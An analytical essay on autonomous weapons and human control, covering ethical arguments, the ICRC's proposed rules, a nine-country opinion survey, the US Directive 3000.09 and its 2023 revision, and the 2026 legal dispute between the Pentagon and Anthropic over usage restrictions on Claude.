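Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons never made a mistake. They believe nobody should die because sensor readings matched a description. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, which summarizes a discussion of the ICRC's views, lists the loss of human dignity as one of the main arguments against these weapons, along with the loss of human agency and the erosion of moral responsibility. A soldier who shoots at an enemy has at least recognized that a person is there and decided to kill that person, but nobody makes that decision when a munition attacks a heat signature.

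Sparrow developed this objection in *Robots and respect* (2016). A reply in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), takes Sparrow to claim that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect, and calls the supposed difference from accepted weapons "illusory". An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates may never see the people it kills, and a mine explodes under whoever steps on it.

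The mine is the weaker of these two examples. Many countries have banned anti-personnel mines, and Sparrow had already condemned them in 2007, partly because nobody who uses one decides who will die. A defender of the dignity argument could answer the shell example by saying that an officer chose to shell this position at this moment. But a commander who sends an autonomous munition to attack vehicles in one small valley over the next ten minutes has made a fairly similar choice. The two cases clearly differ only when the area is large, the search is long, or the machine picks out individual people.

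The argument is therefore strongest against weapons that target people, and it hardly applies to a gun that shoots down missiles, since nobody is aboard them. It also sets the most demanding standard for the human, who must consider the particular people about to die. Snipers can do this, but much of modern warfare doesn't meet that standard, with or without autonomy. Anyone who makes this standard a general rule has to explain why it would not also prohibit most artillery fire.

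### The Red Cross position

The ICRC drew on both law and ethics in its position of 12 May 2021, which recommended new binding rules. It would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon:

- weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- weapons designed or used to apply force against people.

It would restrict all other autonomous weapons. For example, they might be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships, to operate only for a limited time in a limited area, and to be used only away from civilians. People would also have to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

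The ICRC kept both prohibitions in its 2026 paper and added that some weapons should destroy or disable themselves where necessary. It was also more specific about machine learning, saying that a weapon is likely to be indiscriminate by nature if its behavior can change after activation in ways its user cannot foresee. Existing law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. According to the paper, human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians. Much of what the ICRC wants to require is therefore already normal practice, but it fears that militaries are beginning to abandon that practice.

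The ban on targeting people is easier to justify by law than by dignity. A weapon that destroys a tank usually kills the crew, yet the ICRC would allow such a weapon under restrictions. If letting a machine choose who dies violates human dignity, it violates the crew's dignity too. The legal argument better explains why tanks and people are treated differently, because a tank is a military objective by its nature, whereas a soldier on foot gains protection by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight.

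The ICRC has continued to press for a treaty. In August 2026 its working paper, ICRC (2026), listed elements for one, and in a November statement the ICRC (2026) regretted that a CCW review conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Four days later the organization's president, Spoljaric (2026), told the UN Security Council in *ICRC president* that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

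### Catching the machine's mistakes

A more practical reason for supervision is safety, since a person may notice that the weapon is about to hit a civilian bus. Weapons should arguably meet standards at least as strict as those for other automated machines. An ICRC (2019) paper for the Geneva talks pointed out that industry standards for factory robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for human supervision, intervention and deactivation, or else for a fail-safe.

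Autonomous weapons also face deliberate interference that civilian systems such as autopilots normally don't. An enemy will try to hack a weapon, feed it false signals or disguise a target. This probably makes mistakes more likely, so a person who can catch them is more valuable.

To catch a mistake, an operator needs enough time, a working way to stop the weapon, and information that does not come only from the machine's conclusion. If the software misclassifies a bus as an army truck and the screen shows only a truck icon, the operator has nothing to check the icon against. Whether operators catch errors in practice is an empirical question, and automation bias is one reason to doubt that they do.

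This reason for supervision would also disappear if a weapon made fewer mistakes alone than with a person overruling it, because supervision would then cause more deaths. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is more certain of its target, and it does not kill out of fear, anger or revenge. In Simpson and Müller's summary, Arkin holds that using such robots is justified if fewer people die than when humans fight.

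Some evidence supports the criticism of human soldiers in this comparison. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent person. The entry suggests that machines may be more transparent. But a camera and an automatic log on a human-controlled weapon could provide much of that transparency, so this argument supports recording attacks more than it supports automating them.

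An American platoon leader's mistake is a useful test of Arkin's argument. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a battle in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Ramos's platoon of Army Rangers was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight, had taken casualties and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

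Arkin could fairly point out that the leader of this elite unit, which had air support and good communications, still made the wrong decision. A machine would not have been tired, but Ramos does not attribute the mistake to exhaustion or panic. Every available input "pointed in the same direction", and a machine with the same inputs might well have fired too. Ramos thinks software that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Such software could have advised the platoon leader without any power to fire.

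The incident is also awkward for supporters of human control, because a person's judgment did not prevent the mistake. Having a person in charge at least settled who was responsible, since Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision had been Ramos's own.

Ramos concludes more broadly that AI "computes; it does not judge" and so cannot replace people in close ground combat, though autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. One incident cannot establish that, and AI has improved too quickly for anyone to be confident about what it will never do on a crowded street. Supporting Arkin's claim, like the argument from precision, still requires a direct comparison of human and machine errors. Even if machines made fewer errors on average, that would not settle the matter, because a software fault can recur in every copy of a weapon until somebody stops them all,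 while an exhausted platoon's mistakes are confined to that platoon.

### Keeping force under command

Militaries also have their own reasons to want people in charge. Commanders need to keep their units from shooting at one another, to stop firing when a ceasefire begins and to avoid starting a fight with a country that is not yet in the war. The ICRC counts escalation among the dangers of autonomous weapons. Suppose two rival navies send autonomous boats into the same strait, and one boat mistakes the other's sudden turn for an attack and fires. If the other boat fires back, both governments may learn of the battle only after it is over.

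Preventing this does not take an operator for every weapon. A commander controls an ordinary missile by choosing when and where to launch it. On a longer mission, the commander also needs some way to change the orders, and the weapon has to be predictable enough to carry them out. The ICRC doubts that complex swarms can be this predictable, because their members may interact in unexpected ways, leaving the commander with only a range of probabilities for what the swarm will do.

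Human troops also misunderstand orders and sometimes disobey them, so it would be unfair to require autonomous weapons to be perfectly predictable. But disobedience can also protect people, as when soldiers refuse an order to shoot prisoners. A force that replaces many of its soldiers with machines has fewer people who could refuse such an order.

### What does the public accept?

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 adults online, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Ipsos ran the survey between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were non-lethal, such as finding supply routes in satellite images, and three involved lethal force. The most autonomous was a defense system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield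 without human intervention".

The table compares the average ratings for that system with those for AI that identifies possible targets for air strikes. The last column shows how strongly people agreed, also on a scale from 1 to 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| Country | AI identifies targets | AI destroys enemy units alone | Machines should never decide alone |
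|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The system that kills without human intervention was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. (The paper mistakenly gives the midpoint as 3.5.) These ratings are hard to reconcile with the strong agreement in the last column. The wording may explain part of the difference, since "defense system" and "enemy units" sound less troubling than machines deciding on life and death.

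The averages may also overstate acceptance, because people with stronger principled objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to leave all six uses unrated. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six, compared with 6.6% in China.

The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, compared with 0.17 for more hawkish views on military force. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to overall support, but it predicted lower ratings for the fully autonomous system. Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who worry about AI's risks to be less supportive, but these people were slightly more supportive. Some of them may think their country needs military AI because its rivals will have it, but the survey cannot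 confirm this.

These results can help governments judge what voters will tolerate, and they suggest that unease about unsupervised killing is not confined to campaigners or to one region. They may also have some legal relevance, because the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision of the law of war, refers to "the dictates of public conscience". But the survey left out several countries, including Ukraine, Russia and Israel, and ratings of a one-sentence scenario reveal little about anyone's conscience. Public approval would also not make an indiscriminate weapon legal, and a poll cannot show whether a weapon complies with the law or whether an operator could stop it in time.

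### Which human role does each purpose need?

| Purpose | Human role | When the person must act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | A commander who can judge every strike the weapon might make, and someone who can cancel an attack if the facts change | Before activation, and where possible until impact |
| Responsibility | An identifiable person who understands the weapon and is free to refuse to use it | Before activation |
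| Dignity | Someone who considers the particular people about to be attacked | Shortly before the strike |
| Machine errors | An operator with independent information, enough time and a working way to stop the weapon | Between target selection and impact |
| Chain of command | A commander who sets the limits and can change or withdraw the order | Before activation and throughout a long mission |

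## What does the US rule on human judgment require?

The main American rule on the human role in lethal force is one sentence in Directive 3000.09. It requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The sentence has not changed since the Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, though the Pentagon rewrote much of the surrounding text in January 2023. In June 2026, the White House ordered another update.

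### The central sentence

The sentence requires designers to build weapons that commanders and operators can use with judgment, but it does not itself require anyone to exercise that judgment. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapons to act with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are orders on when troops may use force.

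The rule covers commanders as well as operators, and it concerns the use of force in general, not each engagement. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the kind of target may therefore supply the judgment, even if nobody approves the strike itself. The Congressional Research Service explains that the rule calls for people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but does not require them to control it manually.

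Senior officers have misunderstood what the rule requires. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, as saying in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a person to take part in the decision to authorize an engagement. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said much the same about lethal attacks on people. Gregory Allen, who wrote the article, replied that no Pentagon policy contains this requirement or the phrase "human in the loop". Pelini's mistake could have had practical effects, because the directive exempts many automatic defenses from its extra review. Some critics of the Pentagon also mistook the directive for a ban. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, notes that Human Rights Watch called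 the 2012 version "the world's first moratorium" on fully autonomous lethal weapons.

The directive does not define "appropriate". The United States explained the term in a paper on human-machine interaction that it submitted to the Geneva talks in August 2018. According to the paper, the term is flexible because no single level of judgment suits every situation. The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare, the circumstances and even the function within a weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is more appropriate, and the paper's examples are three automatic missile defenses: the Phalanx gun, the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system. The paper also describes the rule as "a deliberate decision to permit" weapons whose programming makes targeting "decisions".

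There is a good case for a flexible standard, because a rule strict enough for a weapon that hunts vehicles near a town would make missile defense impossible, and loosening it to allow missile defense would leave it far too weak near the town. But the paper names no minimum, and it predicts that more situations will favor autonomous functions as engineers improve those functions. The Pentagon could therefore greatly reduce the human role without changing the rule. The law of war would still set some limit, since a commander has to be able to judge whether an attack is lawful. An outsider would still find it hard to show that a particular weapon within that limit allowed too little judgment.

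### The supporting rules

Other, more specific paragraphs in the directive require a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intended, and within any other relevant limits. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or get more input from an operator. The rule on area was new in 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, concludes in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the Pentagon therefore cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography".

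The directive requires a weapon to stay within the limits its commander chose, but it sets no maximum for those limits. Israel's Harpy drone can circle a region for up to nine hours waiting for a radar signal, according to CSIS. An American weapon could do the same if its commander intended it to and the Pentagon had approved it.

The weapon's controls must make clear to trained operators which actions the operators perform and which the weapon performs, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. None of these requirements concerns the target, so a screen that showed the target only as an icon, with nothing to check it against, could satisfy all of them. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can understand and audit. This might partly make up for the omission, but the relevant personnel could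 be engineers who examined the software a year before the weapon was used.

Besides running realistic trials, testers of a weapon that uses AI must confirm that the military can quickly reprogram it with new data. Once the weapon is in use, the service that owns it must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. This testing, together with training and doctrine, should provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, stay within its limits and be robust enough to minimize failures.

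"Failure" here includes software errors and broken parts, but also human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A weapon whose code runs perfectly has still failed if a decoy fools it. The directive requires failures to be minimized, but not eliminated. In 2023 the Pentagon added that minimizing them means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

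Some allowance of this kind is unavoidable, because people and machines both make mistakes. But the directive does not define an acceptable level. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and Scharre expected this to help settle how safe an autonomous weapon has to be. The required level of safety ought to depend partly on how many weapons the military plans to use. If a munition attacks the wrong thing once in every 200 engagements, a force that uses 100 of them will probably have no such accident, but one that uses 10,000 should expect about 50.

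### The senior review

Most autonomous weapons that are not purely defensive must go through a senior review as well as the ordinary tests and approvals. The process runs as follows:

1. The service or agency that wants the weapon works out whether it needs the review. If it concludes that the weapon is exempt, Pentagon acquisition rules should require it to document why.
2. If the weapon is not exempt, the service sends a request to the under secretary for policy. A working group of officials from the Pentagon's policy, legal, testing, AI and acquisition offices and the Joint Staff helps to prepare the case, but does not decide it.
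3. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve.
4. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve again, this time together with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.
5. A later version needs both approvals afresh if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

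Research before the first approval falls outside this process. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive does not cover science and technology work. The defense news site Breaking Defense noted that the most advanced autonomous programs, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still at the science and technology stage in February 2023.

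The officials have seven criteria to check at each approval:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it in the way the military plans to use the weapon | Controls, doctrine and training have been shown to allow it |
| Time, area and other limits | The weapon will stay within them, break off or get more input | No separate criterion |
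| Risks to people and things that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for them | No separate criterion |
| Safety and security | The design minimizes failures | Protections are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that reprogramming is fast enough |
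| Training and doctrine | No separate criterion | Operators and commanders use them to understand what the weapon can and cannot do |
| Controls | No separate criterion | Trained operators can readily understand them |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | The weapon's use of AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

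The Pentagon adopted its five AI principles in 2020. One requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

These criteria are demanding, and the second approval usefully requires a demonstration, while the first requires only a good design. However, the criterion on human judgment only repeats the phrase from the central sentence. The officials have no scale for measuring judgment, so they have to decide how much is enough for each weapon.

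Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect staffed bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, from attacks that are sudden or massive, and that select only "materiel", meaning equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, and also select only materiel
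- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of electronic jamming.

These weapons still have to comply with the central sentence and the rules on testing and controls, but no group of senior officials checks that they do.

The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles may be wider than it looks. Scharre points out that it does not require the attack to be sudden or massive. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption relies heavily on the word "defending". He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon to protect itself. If it came across enemy tanks, it could fight them without its makers having needed senior approval, even though tanks usually have people inside. The robot would need an operator who could stop it, but the exemption does not limit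 how far into enemy territory it may go.

Any of the four officials involved in the approvals can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review because of an urgent military need. The rule on human judgment still applies after a waiver, but the waiver removes the main way to check that a weapon complies.

### Four weapons and the flow chart

The 2023 directive includes a flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs the review. A weapon goes through ordinary procurement if an earlier approval already covers it, if the military will use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon, or if it falls under one of the other exemptions. Otherwise, the senior officials must review it.

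A gun on a crewed warship, set to automatic mode to shoot down missiles, is autonomous because it selects its own targets. It still needs no senior review, because it protects a ship with people aboard from a sudden attack, the targets are missiles, and an operator can stop it. An operator-supervised weapon only has to let people stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable, so a gun that fires for a few seconds at a time might qualify even if no sailor could react quickly enough to prevent its first wrong shot.

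A homing missile fired at a chosen formation of tanks is semi-autonomous, because a particular formation counts as a specific target group. The missile may pick which of the tanks to hit. It needs no senior review if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the missile's seeker will find only the chosen tanks when it switches on. That likelihood depends partly on how far the tanks can move before then. At 30 kilometers an hour, they travel one kilometer during a two-minute flight but ten kilometers in 20 minutes. A crew could have good reason to expect the right tanks to be in the seeker's view after two minutes, but would have little reason to expect this after 20 unless somebody kept updating the missile. A missile that also has a mode for finding tanks by itself needs the review regardless of how the crew intends to use it.

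By contrast, a loitering munition programmed to find any tank of one model is autonomous, because a model is not a specific group. Because it is used to attack rather than defend, it also doesn't qualify for the exemptions for operator-supervised weapons. It must go through both stages of the review even if an operator watches the whole flight and can veto the strike.

The officials could approve it, but they would have to consider how long it searches, over what area, and what else it might hit. Both Russia and Ukraine use T-72 tanks, for example, so a munition that recognizes the model may not distinguish one side's tanks from the other's. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) argues that a commander who does not confine such a weapon to a military area can still use it lawfully if it is consistent enough in attacking only military objectives. The commander would also have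 to weigh the likely harm to civilians, taking into account who might be in the area while the weapon is active and how well it selects targets.

The last case is a gun that guards a staffed base and selects people as targets, with an operator who can stop it. The gun needs the senior review, even if it is defending the base from a sudden attack, because the exemption for such defense covers only materiel targets. A device that selected intruders and dazzled them with a bright light would also need the review, because the exemption for non-lethal force is limited to materiel too. If an operator picked each person, the gun would be semi-autonomous and would not need the review.

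The directive's distinction between people and materiel raises the same difficulty as the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. A gun that fires automatically at a truck speeding toward the gate might be exempt, although it would probably kill the driver. The directive doesn't explain why it makes this distinction.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense made these changes, among others, when it replaced the 2012 text:

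| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the weapon | A "human operator" | An "operator" |
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant limits |
| Specific target group | No definition | A particular group, not a type of target |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Must be at the staffed base or aboard the crewed vehicle they protect | May be elsewhere on a network, and may protect uncrewed vehicles |
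| Loss of the radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles must not start selecting their own targets | No separate rule |
| Criteria for senior approval | 11 | 14 |
| Waiver | Three officials request it, and it cannot cover the legal review | One official can request it, with no exception for the legal review |

The 2023 version drops "human" before "operator", but this changes very little because its glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", which excludes computers. The 2012 glossary also defined an operator as a person, so "human" was already redundant. The omission would become important only if a later version dropped or altered the definition.

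The new definition of a specific target group is probably the most useful change. Under the old text, a manufacturer could have argued that all the tanks of one model in a valley were a specific group, so a munition that searched for and attacked them would be semi-autonomous and exempt from review. Scharre calls the definition the new directive's most significant clarification because it helps determine which weapons count as autonomous.

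The exemptions, by contrast, became looser. Under the 2012 text, an exempt weapon had people close by who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Since 2023, those people can be far away. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon could keep firing after the network failed and its operator could no longer see what was happening. The directive requires designers to give operators a way to intervene, but it has no rule for what should happen when one of these weapons loses its connection.

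The old rule on lost links dealt with a similar danger by prohibiting a drone meant to attack only its operator's chosen targets from picking new ones when jamming cut it off. A drone built to pick new targets in this way today would have an autonomous mode and would need the senior review, so the change does not let it avoid that review. But the change does remove a clear instruction to engineers about the failure they are most likely to face in a war with heavy jamming.

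Even under the changed waiver, the services must still have lawyers review every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, because another paragraph of the 2023 directive requires it. But senior officials would no longer have to confirm that the lawyers had finished before troops received the weapon.

Horowitz told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. He later attributed its timing to a requirement that the Pentagon reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. His description of the change is fair for the central sentence and the basic review process, but a clearer process can also lead to more weapons. Before the revision, program managers had not known whom to ask for a review or how to start one, and some leaders had treated the directive as a barrier to building autonomous weapons at all. Michael Klare of the Arms Control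 Association thought the new version was meant to give commanders and managers "a green light", because they now knew which criteria to satisfy.

### Human Rights Watch's criticisms

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, reviewed the 2023 directive with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It welcomed the new geographic limit and the addition of the AI principles, but judged the policy as a whole inadequate. It had raised some of its objections with an unnamed Pentagon official at a briefing for civil society groups on 30 January 2023.

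Several of the objections concern wording, and on these the Pentagon has the stronger case. Human Rights Watch noticed that "will" had replaced "shall", a word that usually signals an obligation. The official correctly answered that the department's style guide forbids "shall". The group also objected that the Pentagon had deleted several references to "control". The official said that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment, which governments in Geneva also disagree about. But the deleted phrases were about unauthorized people, such as hackers, taking control of a weapon, and the new text still requires protection against anyone who interferes with the weapon.

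The new definition of an "unintended engagement" is harder to judge. In 2012 it meant a use of force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not intend to target. The 2023 version covers force "against" such people or objects. Human Rights Watch feared that this left out harm to civilians from an attack on the intended target, such as when a strike damages infrastructure they depend on. The official replied that the aim was to broaden the definition, and it does now cover a shot at the wrong target that misses. Both versions also include unacceptable collateral damage, so the group's example would still count if the damage was severe enough, but lesser accidental damage may no longer count.

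The official's reported answers do not address the change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence", which Human Rights Watch and Scharre both consider a weaker requirement. The new wording is more realistic, because no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat. It also makes the duty easier to meet, because the Pentagon itself decides how much confidence is sufficient.

The group's larger complaint is that the directive prohibits nothing. The Pentagon does not dispute this, and Horowitz told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The group wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those that operate without meaningful human control. The directive instead requires a senior review for a weapon that selects people, and the deputy secretary can waive that review. The law of war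 already bans indiscriminate weapons, and lawyers must review every new weapon, but these safeguards would not satisfy Human Rights Watch, which objects to machines selecting people even when they do so accurately.

Human Rights Watch also complained that neither version explains what an appropriate level of judgment is or who determines it. The second complaint is only partly right, because the three senior officials determine the level for the weapons they review and the services determine it for the rest. But the Pentagon has not published their decisions on how much human judgment an autonomous weapon must allow, and it is unclear whether the senior officials have ever made one. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. When Human Rights Watch and other groups asked about this in 2023, an official declined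 to comment on individual weapons.

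## Who can tighten, loosen or enforce the US rule?

Because Directive 3000.09 is internal policy, the Pentagon's leaders can change or remove its senior review, its limits on time and area, and its rules on controls. The services have to follow the directive until the leaders change it, but people outside the department have few ways to enforce it. For example, a civilian who survived a strike would probably lose a US lawsuit claiming that the weapon had allowed too little human judgment.

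### The order to update the directive

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that, instead of every ten years, "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems".

The White House did not specify whether the rule on human judgment should stay. The Pentagon's update must fit the memorandum's general policy, which could justify a change in either direction. A program manager could easily see the senior review as one of the barriers to rapid deployment that agencies must remove. On a strict reading, however, a munition that seeks out targets on its own when its communications are jammed would fail the memorandum's requirement that AI be controllable. The Pentagon could also comply with a few small edits, because the order does not specify how much has to change.

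The update was due on 3 September. Just Security described it as pending in July, and no new text was public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without releasing it. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, which could contain rules the public will not see.

The Pentagon did not drop the rule in January, though some critics thought it had. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* claimed that Hegseth's AI memorandum of 9 January "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. The unclassified memorandum is about adopting AI faster, and it does not amend the directive. In late March, the Congressional Research Service still described the January 2023 version as the latest and its rule on judgment as current policy.

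The January memorandum could still weaken the rule indirectly. No statute requires the senior review, so the Barrier Removal Board that GovCIO described might try to exempt a weapon from it. It is unclear whether the board could override the directive, which leaves such waivers to the deputy secretary. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also read the memorandum as implying that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints. Human Rights Watch therefore had reason to worry about what might follow, even though it misdescribed what had changed.

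The Pentagon's account of the directive is not reliable either. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defense official as saying in June that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this. If the official meant that the military always keeps someone in the loop in practice, its practice is stricter than its rule, and it could abandon the practice without changing the directive.

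### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon had a dispute with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, an American AI company whose main product is the language model Claude. Anthropic wanted a firmer limit. The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The Pentagon began using versions of Claude made for national security work in March 2025, and that July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". These prohibitions were only contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. The terms did not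 keep Claude out of combat, and NOTUS writes that it reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In his January memorandum, Hegseth then made the demand general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's AI services contracts.

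"Lawful" covers more than the directive permits. The directive is a policy, so a weapon that did not go through the senior review could break the Pentagon's rules and still be lawful. Because US law contains no specific ban on autonomous weapons, a supplier who accepts the clause also accepts that the military may use its product in one. The directive would still govern how the military did so, but the supplier could not count on it staying the same.

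On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

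Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Human Rights Watch reports that Hegseth then quickly signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use".

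The formal designation followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had written the four-page memorandum that justified it. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on contract language.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
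|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 law on buying equipment for national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Interim ruling | Late March: blocked the measures | 8 April: declined to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon |

The San Francisco court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier, but ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and had denied the company a fair process. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has it. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its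 remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. The same court had issued the March order, which Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* described as blocking the government while the lawsuit proceeded.

The Washington court deferred much more to the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its information systems posed a national security risk. One of the three judges dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority also held that Hegseth had not violated the Constitution, which is hard to reconcile with the August ruling. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open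 in mid-November.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems for now. The August ruling went against the much broader attempt to cut Anthropic off from the rest of the government and from every defense contractor. Neither case was about whether the military may let an AI system choose whom to kill.

### Who should set the limit?

The Pentagon argues that military decisions belong to elected leaders and the officers under them, and that a company's terms of service should not restrict what the law allows. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons and simply wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes".

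Even if the Pentagon had no interest in such weapons, it would have good reason to object to the prohibition, because accepting it could mean depending on a supplier's reading of the contract during a war. Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. That would be unworkable during a missile attack. But the San Francisco court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and a contract could define the exceptions in advance.

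The first of Anthropic's two arguments was about reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company proposed the limits because of what it knew about its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not to second-guess how the military conducts operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A developer probably knows more than its customers about where its model fails, which is a strong reason to listen to it. But the argument would no longer hold if models became reliable enough, and the military's own testers ought to be able to check it.

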